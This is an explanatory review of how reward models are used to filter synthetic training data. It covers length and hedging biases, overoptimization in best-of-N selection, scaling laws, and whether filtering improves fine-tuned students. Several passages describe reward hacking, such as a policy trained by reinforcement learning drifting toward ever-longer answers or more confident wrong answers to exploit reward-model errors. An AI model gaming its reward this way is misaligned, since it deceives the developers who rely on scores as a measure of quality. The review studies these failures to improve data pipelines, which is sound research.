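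Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that training on verbosity ratings helps a reward model separate length from quality. Their data should also have helped, because annotators' helpfulness ratings correlated only weakly with response length (0.08).

The RM-Bench results give this argument limited support. NVIDIA's model, which predicts verbosity, scored 25 points lower in the hard setting than in the easy one, compared with 47 points lower for the older Skywork model. But the drop was only 17 points for InternLM2's reward model and about 10 for the newer Skywork model, both of which give a single score. These models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting verbosity. Still, NVIDIA's model scored close to chance in the hard setting, and other developers have reduced the bias much further without predicting verbosity.

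Efforts to remove length bias can also go too far. For a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues collected correct answers of about 171 words, incorrect answers of about 184 words and padded versions of the correct answers of about 477 words. Padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, so a reward model should prefer the padded version to the incorrect answer as often as it prefers the short version. An older model was at chance when the correct answer was short but chose it much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded.

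Fein's group corrected both errors by editing the hidden state just before the model computes its score. They averaged the hidden states for padded answers, subtracted the average for short ones and scaled the difference to a length of 1. This gives a direction, **p**, that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from each hidden state, **h**:

**h**_new = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**.

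The method narrowed the gap between padded and short answers without reducing accuracy on the short ones. It worked less well for sycophancy, where a reward model favors answers that agree with the user, probably because no single direction captures sycophancy.

Subtracting a penalty for length is simpler but can replace the length bias with another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning on the Skywork score minus a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. Lamparth's group also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating another.

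*PIKA* (2025) examined how much length affects a reward model's choice among ordinary candidates for synthetic data, using 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average, and the reward model picked the longest response for 30.8% of prompts. The paper concludes that length isn't the dominant factor, which seems right, but 30.8% is about one and a half times the 20% expected by chance. Some of the longer responses may have been better.

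### Confident mistakes

A reward model scores a response without looking anything up, so it can catch a factual error only if the error contradicts what the model learned in training. The Skywork model failed on about 15% of the factuality prompts in RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues labeled the responses to those prompts with two LLM judges and kept only the ones on which both agreed. An error that both judges missed would count as a correct answer, so the true failure rate could be higher.

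Expressions of doubt make these errors more likely. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others direct. When both versions were wrong, all five reward models more often gave the direct one the higher score, though the hedged one should have scored higher because it warns the reader. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A developer who filters synthetic answers with such a model will tend to discard answers that honestly express doubt, including correct ones.

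### Rewording

Two responses with the same content should get nearly the same score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, using 100 questions each about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. They changed each response in four ways. One change altered the central cultural fact, which should change the score. The other three rephrased the sentences, removed explicit mentions of the culture, or translated the response into another language.

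The group tested ten reward models, and only three reacted more to the changed fact than to the surface edits. The other seven also had lower accuracy on the group's cultural benchmark. The translation test is a little unfair, since someone who asks a question in Arabic usually wants an answer in Arabic. But rephrasing shouldn't matter, and a model that reacts strongly to it will sometimes rank two generated answers by their wording alone.

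### People who disagree

Some ranking errors are unavoidable because people want different things. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. A Bradley-Terry model trained on their choices would score A higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. That score gap fits the group's choices as a whole, but it ranks the two responses wrongly for the 40% who prefer B.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well reward models predict individual preferences. It used 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered these points and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of response highly for general quality, with averages between 4.3 and 5.0 out of 5. On the user's own criteria, the responses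 that covered the points averaged about 4.9 and those that avoided them averaged about 1.5.

The highest accuracy in any of three subject areas was 75.9%, from Gemini-3-Flash. The Skywork model scored between 67% and 72%. The models didn't see any information about the user in the main test, so their errors don't only reflect an inability to adapt. The models could still beat chance because most people would often want the same points as the user, and because the rejected responses were slightly less helpful overall. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage in judging responses that it wrote. But adding each user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate, so the missing information wasn't the only problem. Accuracy recovered when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

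An average preference may be good enough for a developer building a general dataset, but the selected responses will consistently reflect majority taste, even on prompts where a large minority would choose differently.

### Does a higher score make a reward model more useful?

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-N, using 113 reward models. One language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the researchers graded the picks. The RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the grades, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation. But the reward models ranged from poor to excellent, so even with this correlation, the test may not reliably separate two good ones.

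Better ranking also can't help much when the candidates differ little in quality. In a best-of-10 test on grade-school mathematics, Chen and colleagues' system scored 97.8% and the plain judge scored 97.7%, while perfect selection would have scored 97.9%.

RewardBench 2 scores are less closely linked to results in reinforcement learning. Malik's group used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similar average scores, around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different line of models than the one being trained or because they had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the method behind a top reward model to one's own model, instead of using that reward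 model directly.

This difference is plausible because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, on responses from a fixed generator, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The model in training also moves toward whatever earns a high score, including kinds of responses that no benchmark covers. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the language model to write longer and longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable. NVIDIA concluded that a reward model's resistance to this kind of exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score.

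*R-Align* (2026) found that reward models' ordinary accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with results after reinforcement learning. A score that also checked whether the reward model's written reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3. The gap may be partly due to the narrow range of the models' accuracies on that dataset, which all fell between 73% and 76%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) improved predictions of these results by accounting for how much harm an error does in training, but it still calls robust evaluation of reward models an open challenge.

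A benchmark seems to predict results best when it resembles the intended use. In the cultural study, scores on a translation of the original RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in models' performance on cultural tasks after reinforcement learning, while scores on the purpose-built cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. For counseling conversations, the difference is too small to mean much, with *PRMB* (2026) reporting a rank correlation with best-of-N results of 0.633 for RewardBench 2 and 0.700 for a specialized benchmark.

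The figures for personalization are much lower. Ma and colleagues found that their benchmark's rankings of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. For two earlier personalized benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues compared only six reward models, and with six items a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Neither 0.26 nor 0.37 is therefore statistically distinguishable from zero, although they describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor.

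Nathan Lambert, who helped develop RewardBench 2, told VentureBeat in *Your AI models are failing in production* that developers can use the benchmark's scores to choose a reward model for filtering data. The best-of-N result supports this for the selection step, since many data pipelines also keep the highest-scoring response. But his group graded the selected responses and didn't train a student model on them.

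## What happens when only the highest-scoring responses are kept?

Keeping only the highest-scoring of N responses usually improves quality while N is small. As N grows, quality can level off or fall, even though the scores of the selected responses keep rising. The decline, which researchers call overoptimization, comes from responses that the reward model scores far too highly. These may be rare, but sampling more candidates makes getting one more likely, and it will probably have the highest score.

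### Why the top of the ranking matters most

Imagine that a generator writes a huge number of responses to one prompt and a reward model ranks them. Let *u* be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), and let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of the responses at that position. The expected quality of the response that best-of-N keeps is

*V*(*N*) = ∫ *Q*(*u*) *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*,

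where the integral runs from 0 to 1. A response at position *u* outscores another random response with probability *u*, so it outscores *N* − 1 others with probability *u*^(*N*−1). Any of the *N* responses could be the winner, which gives the factor *N*. At *N* = 1, every position counts equally, and *V*(1) is the generator's average quality. As *N* grows, the weight moves toward *u* = 1.

When only the highest-scoring of *N* responses is kept, the chance that it comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^*N*, which is 4% at *N* = 4, 15% at *N* = 16, 47% at *N* = 64 and 92% at *N* = 256. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the usual measures of a reward model average over the whole ranking, but best-of-64 almost never selects from most of it. Even if a reward model ranked the other 99% of responses perfectly, nearly half of best-of-64 selections would depend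 on how it ranked the top 1%.

The reward model's ordinary accuracy determines whether a second candidate helps. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that, for questions with a correct answer, best-of-2 beats a single response if the reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one more than half the time. With many candidates, success depends on whether the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one, so only the top scores in each group matter.

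### An example with three responses

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes a generator that can give only three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability | True quality | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly scores A above B, but it gives the highest score to C, which is rare and the worst of the three. Gans uses the example to show how reinforcement learning can go wrong, but the same numbers also give the probability that best-of-*N* keeps each response. It keeps C if C appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.98^*N*. It keeps B only if all *N* responses are B, which has probability 0.49^*N*. Otherwise it keeps A.

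| N | Keeps A | Keeps B | Keeps C | Expected score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

Quality peaks at *N* = 4. From *N* = 19 onward, the selected response is worse on average than one picked at random, while the expected score keeps rising toward 0.64. Yet this reward model would do well on an ordinary test. When two random responses differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time, and 92% was enough to lead RewardBench in 2024.

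The decline comes late because C is rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a similar example with five responses, in which one reward model overrates a worthless response that the generator writes half the time. Quality then falls immediately, from 0.31 for a single response to 0.18 for best-of-2.

### Measuring overoptimization

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they called the "gold" reward, as the true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.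 They then selected responses with the smaller models and checked the gold scores of those responses.

Their formula for best-of-N uses a distance, *d*, between the selected responses and the generator's usual ones:

*d* = √(log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*).

The expression under the root is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The distance grows slowly, from 0.8 at *N* = 4 to 1.8 at *N* = 64 and 3.2 at *N* = 60,000. The gain in gold score was close to

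*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* is the initial rate of improvement and *β* determines how quickly errors in the reward model cancel it. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *N* = 1,000 and then tested its prediction at *N* = 60,000.

By this formula, if quality peaks at *N* = 4, the whole gain is gone by about *N* = 34, but if it peaks at *N* = 64, the gain isn't gone until *N* reaches almost 900,000. Best-of-N is therefore riskiest when the reward model is already unreliable at small *N*.

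Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so selection could go further before quality fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger generator gained less from selection, but the quality of its responses peaked at nearly the same distance.

Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*). It can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N can, because each update builds on the last. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, even though they don't use a separate reward model. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

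The gold reward is a weak substitute for human judgment. Its scores lack the inconsistency of human ratings, and they can't show when people would choose a response that only looks good. The gold and smaller reward models also came from the same family, so they may have shared errors that the experiment couldn't detect.

### How much selection can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

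√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that selection is allowed to reach. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more selection can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses.

For best-of-N, *K* is close to log *N* − 1 when *N* is large, so the useful number of candidates should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't give a specific *N* because the constant depends on how well comparisons on some prompts generalize to others.

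Extra data helps only a little. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 40,000, roughly the sizes of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference, would raise √log *M* by only 7%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold score reached at any *N*. With the smallest reward model, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, but log *M* explained 99.0% and fit slightly better than √log *M* when the labels contained noise. The experiment strongly supports slow, logarithmic growth but gives less support to the square root.

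This work gives developers a reason to base the amount of selection on how much preference data they have. It shares the main weakness of the 2022 study, which is that a reward model stands in for people. The researchers also used the gold score to find the best *N*, which a developer without such a score can't do.

### Why the shape of the errors matters

Even when more selection keeps improving quality, the winning response's score overstates how good it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calls this an "optimizer's curse", in which the candidate with the highest measured value is likely to have a positive measurement error.

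Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 scores will be about 3.5 points above average, but the quality of that response will be only about 1.8 points above average. The rest of the difference is error, which accounts for half of the variation in scores. As more responses are sampled, the quality of the top-scoring one still rises, but more slowly than its score.

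With other error distributions, quality may stop rising or fall. Suppose half of the responses are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. The score is the true quality plus a random error. A bad response needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a good one needs an error of only 9. What a score of 10 reveals therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. The table gives the odds that a response is good for three error distributions:

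| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's *t* errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 13,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | Over 10^43 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

If a reward model's errors are normally distributed, very large errors are extremely rare, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, increases in the score beyond a certain point provide no further evidence. Student's *t* distribution has heavy tails, so an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, and an extreme score provides almost no information about the response's quality.

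Gui and colleagues prove the general result for independent errors and a true quality with a fixed maximum. As *N* grows, the quality of best-of-N responses approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace, and returns to the generator's average if they are heavy-tailed. In the *t* example above, quality is highest at *N* = 11. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality declined when the tails were heavy enough, but not with normal or Laplace errors.

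Selection can end up worse than random if errors are larger for bad responses. This might happen in mathematics if correct solutions tend to resemble each other, while incorrect ones range from obvious nonsense to very persuasive mistakes. Yano and colleagues analyze the case where the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow normal distributions with means *μ*_c and *μ*_w and standard deviations *σ*_c and *σ*_w. If correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones vary more, the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

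*N** = exp[(*μ*_c − *μ*_w)² / (2(*σ*_w − *σ*_c)²)].

Suppose correct responses average 1 point more than incorrect ones and have a standard deviation of 1. *N** is about 3,000 if the standard deviation for incorrect responses is 1.25, but only about 7 if it is 1.5. A modest difference in spread can therefore change *N** greatly, although the formula is an approximation for large *N* and accuracy can start to fall before *N**.

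A test with a limited number of candidates can't rule out a decline with more candidates. If the reward model badly overrates one response in 10,000, a best-of-64 test will include such a response for fewer than 1% of prompts. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a curve keeps rising beyond the largest *N* tested.

### How often does quality fall in practice?

Gui and colleagues also examined real responses whose correctness was known, taken from a public collection with 32 responses per prompt. The responses covered five tasks: mathematics, difficult science questions, general knowledge, format instructions and Python programming. Pairing each task with each of 13 reward models gave 65 combinations.

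In 59 of them, the four highest-scoring responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at *N* = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by *N* = 32. Three others made the results worse as soon as *N* exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by *N* = 32.

The model with the 7.6-point loss was NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reward model, whose training data, HelpSteer2, included no prompts with code. The missing code may not have caused the loss, but it is a good reason not to use such a model to choose between programs when unit tests are available.

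In a separate test, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics problems. None of the four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found much larger problems outside programming. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and used a reward model from the Open Assistant project to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

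The two studies got different results even with the same reward model, a small one from the Skywork family, on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues reported a decline, while Gui and colleagues found no clear one up to *N* = 256. The studies used different generators, and a reward model may be reliable on one generator's mistakes but not on another's. Some of the losses in Yu's study may also come from formatting, because the prompts required the final answer in a particular form and the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that didn't use it.

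Declines therefore seem uncommon at the values of *N* typical of data pipelines, such as the four responses per prompt for LLM-jp-4 or the 16 for some of NVIDIA's data. At *N* = 4, only 4% of selections come from the top 1% of scores. A developer who instead pools all responses and keeps the top 1% relies entirely on those top scores, even with one response per prompt.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to sample fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues tested this by dividing the prompts in half. If the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than average on one half, they capped the number of candidates, *N*, at the value that worked best there and applied that cap to the other half. Otherwise they kept *N* = 32. The cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six problem cases. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was only 0.85 points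 because most didn't need a cap.

Selection that favors high-ranking responses without always taking the top one did about as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.7 points.

Ordinary ranking accuracy was also a good warning sign. Given one case where a cap helped and one where it didn't, ranking accuracy identified the case where it helped 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the check on the top four responses. Average accuracy rarely hid a failure at the top in this collection, though in theory it can. However, the researchers measured accuracy on the same tasks, so a score on a general benchmark wouldn't necessarily give the same warning.

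Both checks require responses with known quality. Yano and colleagues propose a way to choose *N* without such responses. They fit two normal distributions to the reward scores, assume that the one with the higher mean represents correct responses, and stop sampling when the formula for *N** predicts a decline. But that assumption would be false if the reward model gave incorrect responses higher scores, and this could not be detected from the scores alone. Gui and colleagues found that another statistic based only on scores, the spread of the highest ones, was worse than chance at predicting where a cap would help.

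Another remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. A developer can also penalize responses on which the models disagree, so that a very high score from one model isn't enough for a response to be kept.

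Wahi warns that the reward models in an ensemble may share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated selection can exploit their common weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Wahi cites, concluded that ensembles reduce this exploitation but don't eliminate it.

Pessimistic selection lowers the scores of responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden state for typical responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unusual, so they used its error, *e*, as a penalty:

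adjusted score = reward score − *λe*,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K questions and then tested it on all three sets of problems. The table gives accuracy at *N* = 512:

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
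| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on every set, but on the two harder ones, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward score worked even better. Much of the benefit therefore came from relying less on a poor reward model, and the penalty might help a stronger one much less.

An earlier pessimistic method, from Huang and colleagues in 2025, instead keeps the selected responses, taken together, close to the generator's usual output. Yu and colleagues report that it prevents quality from falling as *N* grows but rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen *N*.

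Both methods favor typical responses. This is useful when the goal is one correct answer, but a training set also needs variety, and a strong penalty could remove good responses that are unusual.

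## Does filtering by reward score produce better fine-tuned models?

Filtering by reward score usually produces a better fine-tuned model than a random sample of the same size, in the few tests that isolate the effect of filtering. The gain is modest and depends on the dataset, and a model trained on the filtered data seldom outperforms one trained on the whole pool. The choice of prompts and of the model that generates the data has often mattered more than filtering.

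### What a fair test requires

To isolate the effect of filtering, a developer who has generated 100,000 examples could train two copies of the same student model with the same settings, one on the 20,000 examples that a reward model scores highest and one on 20,000 random examples from the same pool. Comparing the filtered student only with last year's model would not isolate the effect, because any improvement could also come from a better generator, new prompts or a different training method.

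The evaluator should also be unrelated to the filter. A reward model that gives long answers higher scores will select long answers, and the student will learn to write them. An LLM judge with the same bias will then rate that student higher even if its answers are no better. Answer keys and unit tests avoid this problem.

Comparing a filtered set with the full pool, rather than with a random sample, better reflects the choice developers face. They have already generated every example by the time they filter, so discarding some only saves training time. If a filtered set beats a random sample but not the full pool, it is worth using only when training time is scarce.

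### The flagship results

In NVIDIA's 2024 report on Nemotron-4 340B, the model scored 6.79 on MT-Bench after the first SFT stage, 7.99 after the second and 8.22 at the end of post-training. MT-Bench uses an LLM judge to grade answers to requests and follow-up questions from 1 to 10.

NVIDIA used its reward model to drop weak conversations and rank preference pairs, but other changes between stages could also explain these gains, which are often taken as evidence for filtering. The first stage contained only coding examples, and the second added general conversations, which would raise MT-Bench scores with or without a filter. Later stages also changed the prompts and the loss. NVIDIA didn't publish a version of any stage with randomly chosen examples.

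The HelpSteer2 experiments are more informative because Wang and colleagues applied the same reward model to two pools. Open Assistant has 56,000 conversations written by volunteers, and their quality is very uneven. Daring Anteater has 100,000 conversations, about 93% of them synthetic. Most came from an earlier version of Nemotron-4 340B and from Mixtral. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 70B.

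The researchers left both pools unfiltered and used a method called SteerLM. The reward model rates every response on the five HelpSteer attributes, and the student learns to write responses that match a given set of ratings. Bad responses stay in the training set as examples of low ratings. After training, the developer requests the ratings they want, in this case 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity.

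The last two columns of the table below show how often an LLM judge preferred the student's answer to a reference model's answer. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for answer length.

| Pool and method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant, ordinary SFT | 6.75 | 13.9% | 9.8% |
| Open Assistant, SteerLM | 7.44 | 20.9% | 19.2% |
| Daring Anteater, ordinary SFT | 7.96 | 32.9% | 39.6% |
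| Daring Anteater, SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1% | 39.3% |
| Daring Anteater, SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 29.9% | 39.1% |

The reward model improved all three scores substantially on the human pool, but on the mostly synthetic pool it raised MT-Bench by only 0.21 and didn't improve the other two. Wang and colleagues suggest that the synthetic responses were mostly good already, which left less for the reward model to correct. The top score of 8.28 took two further rounds of training, in which the student wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and learned most from those whose ratings came closest to the requested ones. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to decide which version of each model to keep, so the MT-Bench gains are probably slightly overstated.

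The choice of data pool had a larger effect than the choice of reward model. Switching from Open Assistant to Daring Anteater raised the MT-Bench score by 1.21 points with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues first trained the student with DPO on 7,221 pairs that people had rated. They then generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained the student on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. Its MT-Bench score rose from 8.04 to 8.09 and its Arena-Hard score from 41.8% to 42.5%, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 30.7% to 29.2%. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval changes are within the margin of error, so ranking 200,000 generated responses added little or nothing to what the student had learned from a much smaller set of human ratings. The reward model was trained on those same ratings, so its scores may have added little new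 information.

### Comparisons of equal size

*CROWDSELECT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the ideal test. The researchers used a public collection of 100,000 prompts, each answered by 19 models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4. Three reward models had scored the answers. The researchers built eight sets of 1,000 prompts and trained a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) on each set three times, once with the highest-scoring answers, once with random answers, and once with answers chosen at random from the top five.

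Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers produced a better model than fine-tuning on random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons (eight sets of prompts, two benchmarks). Averaged over the eight sets, the MT-Bench score was 4.79 with the highest-scoring answers and 4.60 with random ones. The model scored 4.30 before fine-tuning, so random answers gave about 60% of the improvement that the highest-scoring answers did. On Arena-Hard, the highest-scoring answers had an advantage of between two and three points. Choosing randomly from the five highest-scoring answers worked as well as using the highest-scoring one on MT-Bench, but no better than choosing randomly from all the answers on Arena-Hard.

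This is good evidence that the scores carry useful information, with two reservations. First, 19 models of very different strength wrote the answers, so picking the best answer often meant picking a stronger generator. A developer who samples several answers from one model should expect a smaller gain. Second, the evaluator was DeepSeek-V3, an LLM judge that could share the reward models' bias toward length or formatting.

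*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports a more independent evaluation. The company Atla trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 public datasets to judge other models' answers. Atla scored four of the largest datasets with the reward model ArmoRM because it suspected that their quality varied a lot. It then compared training samples of equal size, such as 20,000 examples selected with ArmoRM and 20,000 random ones. Because the trained model was itself a judge, Atla could compare its verdicts with the existing labels in held-out datasets.

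Filtering was highly effective on some of the four datasets and made less difference on others. Atla published these results only as a chart. It used trial runs like these to set the threshold for each dataset and to decide which filtered datasets to include. That is a sensible way to build a model, but the thresholds may have been partly fitted to the test. These were also the datasets where Atla most expected filtering to help.

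A third comparison used an LLM judge as the filter. Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, had GPT-4o mini write 10,000 instructions and responses, then revise each response using feedback on the strengths of 1,000 carefully chosen reference examples. GPT-4o mini then compared each revision with its first draft, and the researchers kept the roughly 5,000 examples where it preferred the revision.

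Students trained on samples of the filtered examples did better on AlpacaEval than students trained on random samples of the same size. A student trained on 4,000 filtered examples scored 42.6%, compared with 44.0% for one trained on all 10,000. The standard error is about 1.7 points, so the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. A student trained on 8,000 examples chosen for varied wording scored 42.4%. Filtering therefore removed more than half of the training data with little loss in score, but no filtered set beat the whole pool. The filter and the evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo, both came from OpenAI, so they are more likely to favor the same kinds of responses than the filter and evaluator in Atla's test.

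Revising the responses helped more clearly than filtering them. A student model trained on 10,000 unrevised responses scored 39.0% on AlpacaEval and 29.8% on Arena-Hard. Training on revised responses raised the scores to 44.0% and 35.9%. It may be better to have a model fix a weak response than to discard it, because fixing it keeps the prompt in the training set.

### More accurate reward models, similar students

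If selection matters, a more accurate reward model should produce a better student. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the reward model Mix-GRM to write both broad and deep critiques, tested this by using five reward models to build preference pairs for the same student. The table compares each reward model's average accuracy on five benchmarks with the student's scores after DPO.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Student: following instructions | Student: mathematics |
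|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 5.3 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 65.2% | 11.1 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1-Instruct | 70.1% | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| RubricRM-8B | 74.7% | 10.5 | 45.9 |
| FARE-8B | 75.9% | 12.0 | 45.8 |
| Mix-GRM | 79.4% | 12.1 | 46.4 |

Preference tuning roughly doubled the instruction-following score whichever reward model was used. The most accurate reward model produced the best student, but accuracy varied by 14 points across the reward models, while the students' scores varied by only 1.6 points in instruction following and 0.8 in mathematics. RubricRM produced the student that was worst at following instructions, although it was almost 10 points more accurate than DeepSeek-GRM.

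The differences were much larger when the same reward models chose answers directly. In a best-of-10 test on problems from the MATH benchmark, Mix-GRM's choices were correct 43.2% of the time and FARE's 35.2%. The students trained on their pairs scored 27.1% and 26.9% on MATH. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the two tests used different models to write the answers. One likely reason for the contrast is that every wrong choice lowers the score in best-of-10, whereas a student learns from the general tendency of many pairs, so errors that don't all lean in one direction partly cancel.

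Zhang's group did not include a control with randomly ordered pairs. Such pairs would give DPO little consistent signal, so the ranking must account for some of the gain. Ranking pairs by a crude rule, such as always preferring the longer answer or the answer from a larger model, would be a more informative control, because it would show how much of the doubling is possible without a reward model.

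### Filters that didn't help, or that nobody tested on a student

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments while building an open dataset of reasoning examples in mathematics, code and science. They tried many ways of filtering and verifying the generator's answers, but none produced a significantly better student model than keeping every answer, so they left the step out. Their benchmarks had known answers, so biases shared by the filter and the evaluator can't explain the result.

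Filtering the questions did help when it kept those that a language model rated as difficult or answered at length. The generator was a strong reasoning model, and its long answers probably contained useful steps even when the final result was wrong. The K2 Team made the same argument for not verifying its synthetic pretraining text.

Other studies show that a filter removes bad examples, but not that the model trained on the filtered data improves. In *FALCON*, Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026) generated training data for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in plain English into a database query. The most common defect in such data is a query that runs but answers a different question. They trained a small model to detect this defect, using more than 9,000 question-query pairs, half of which they had deliberately corrupted.

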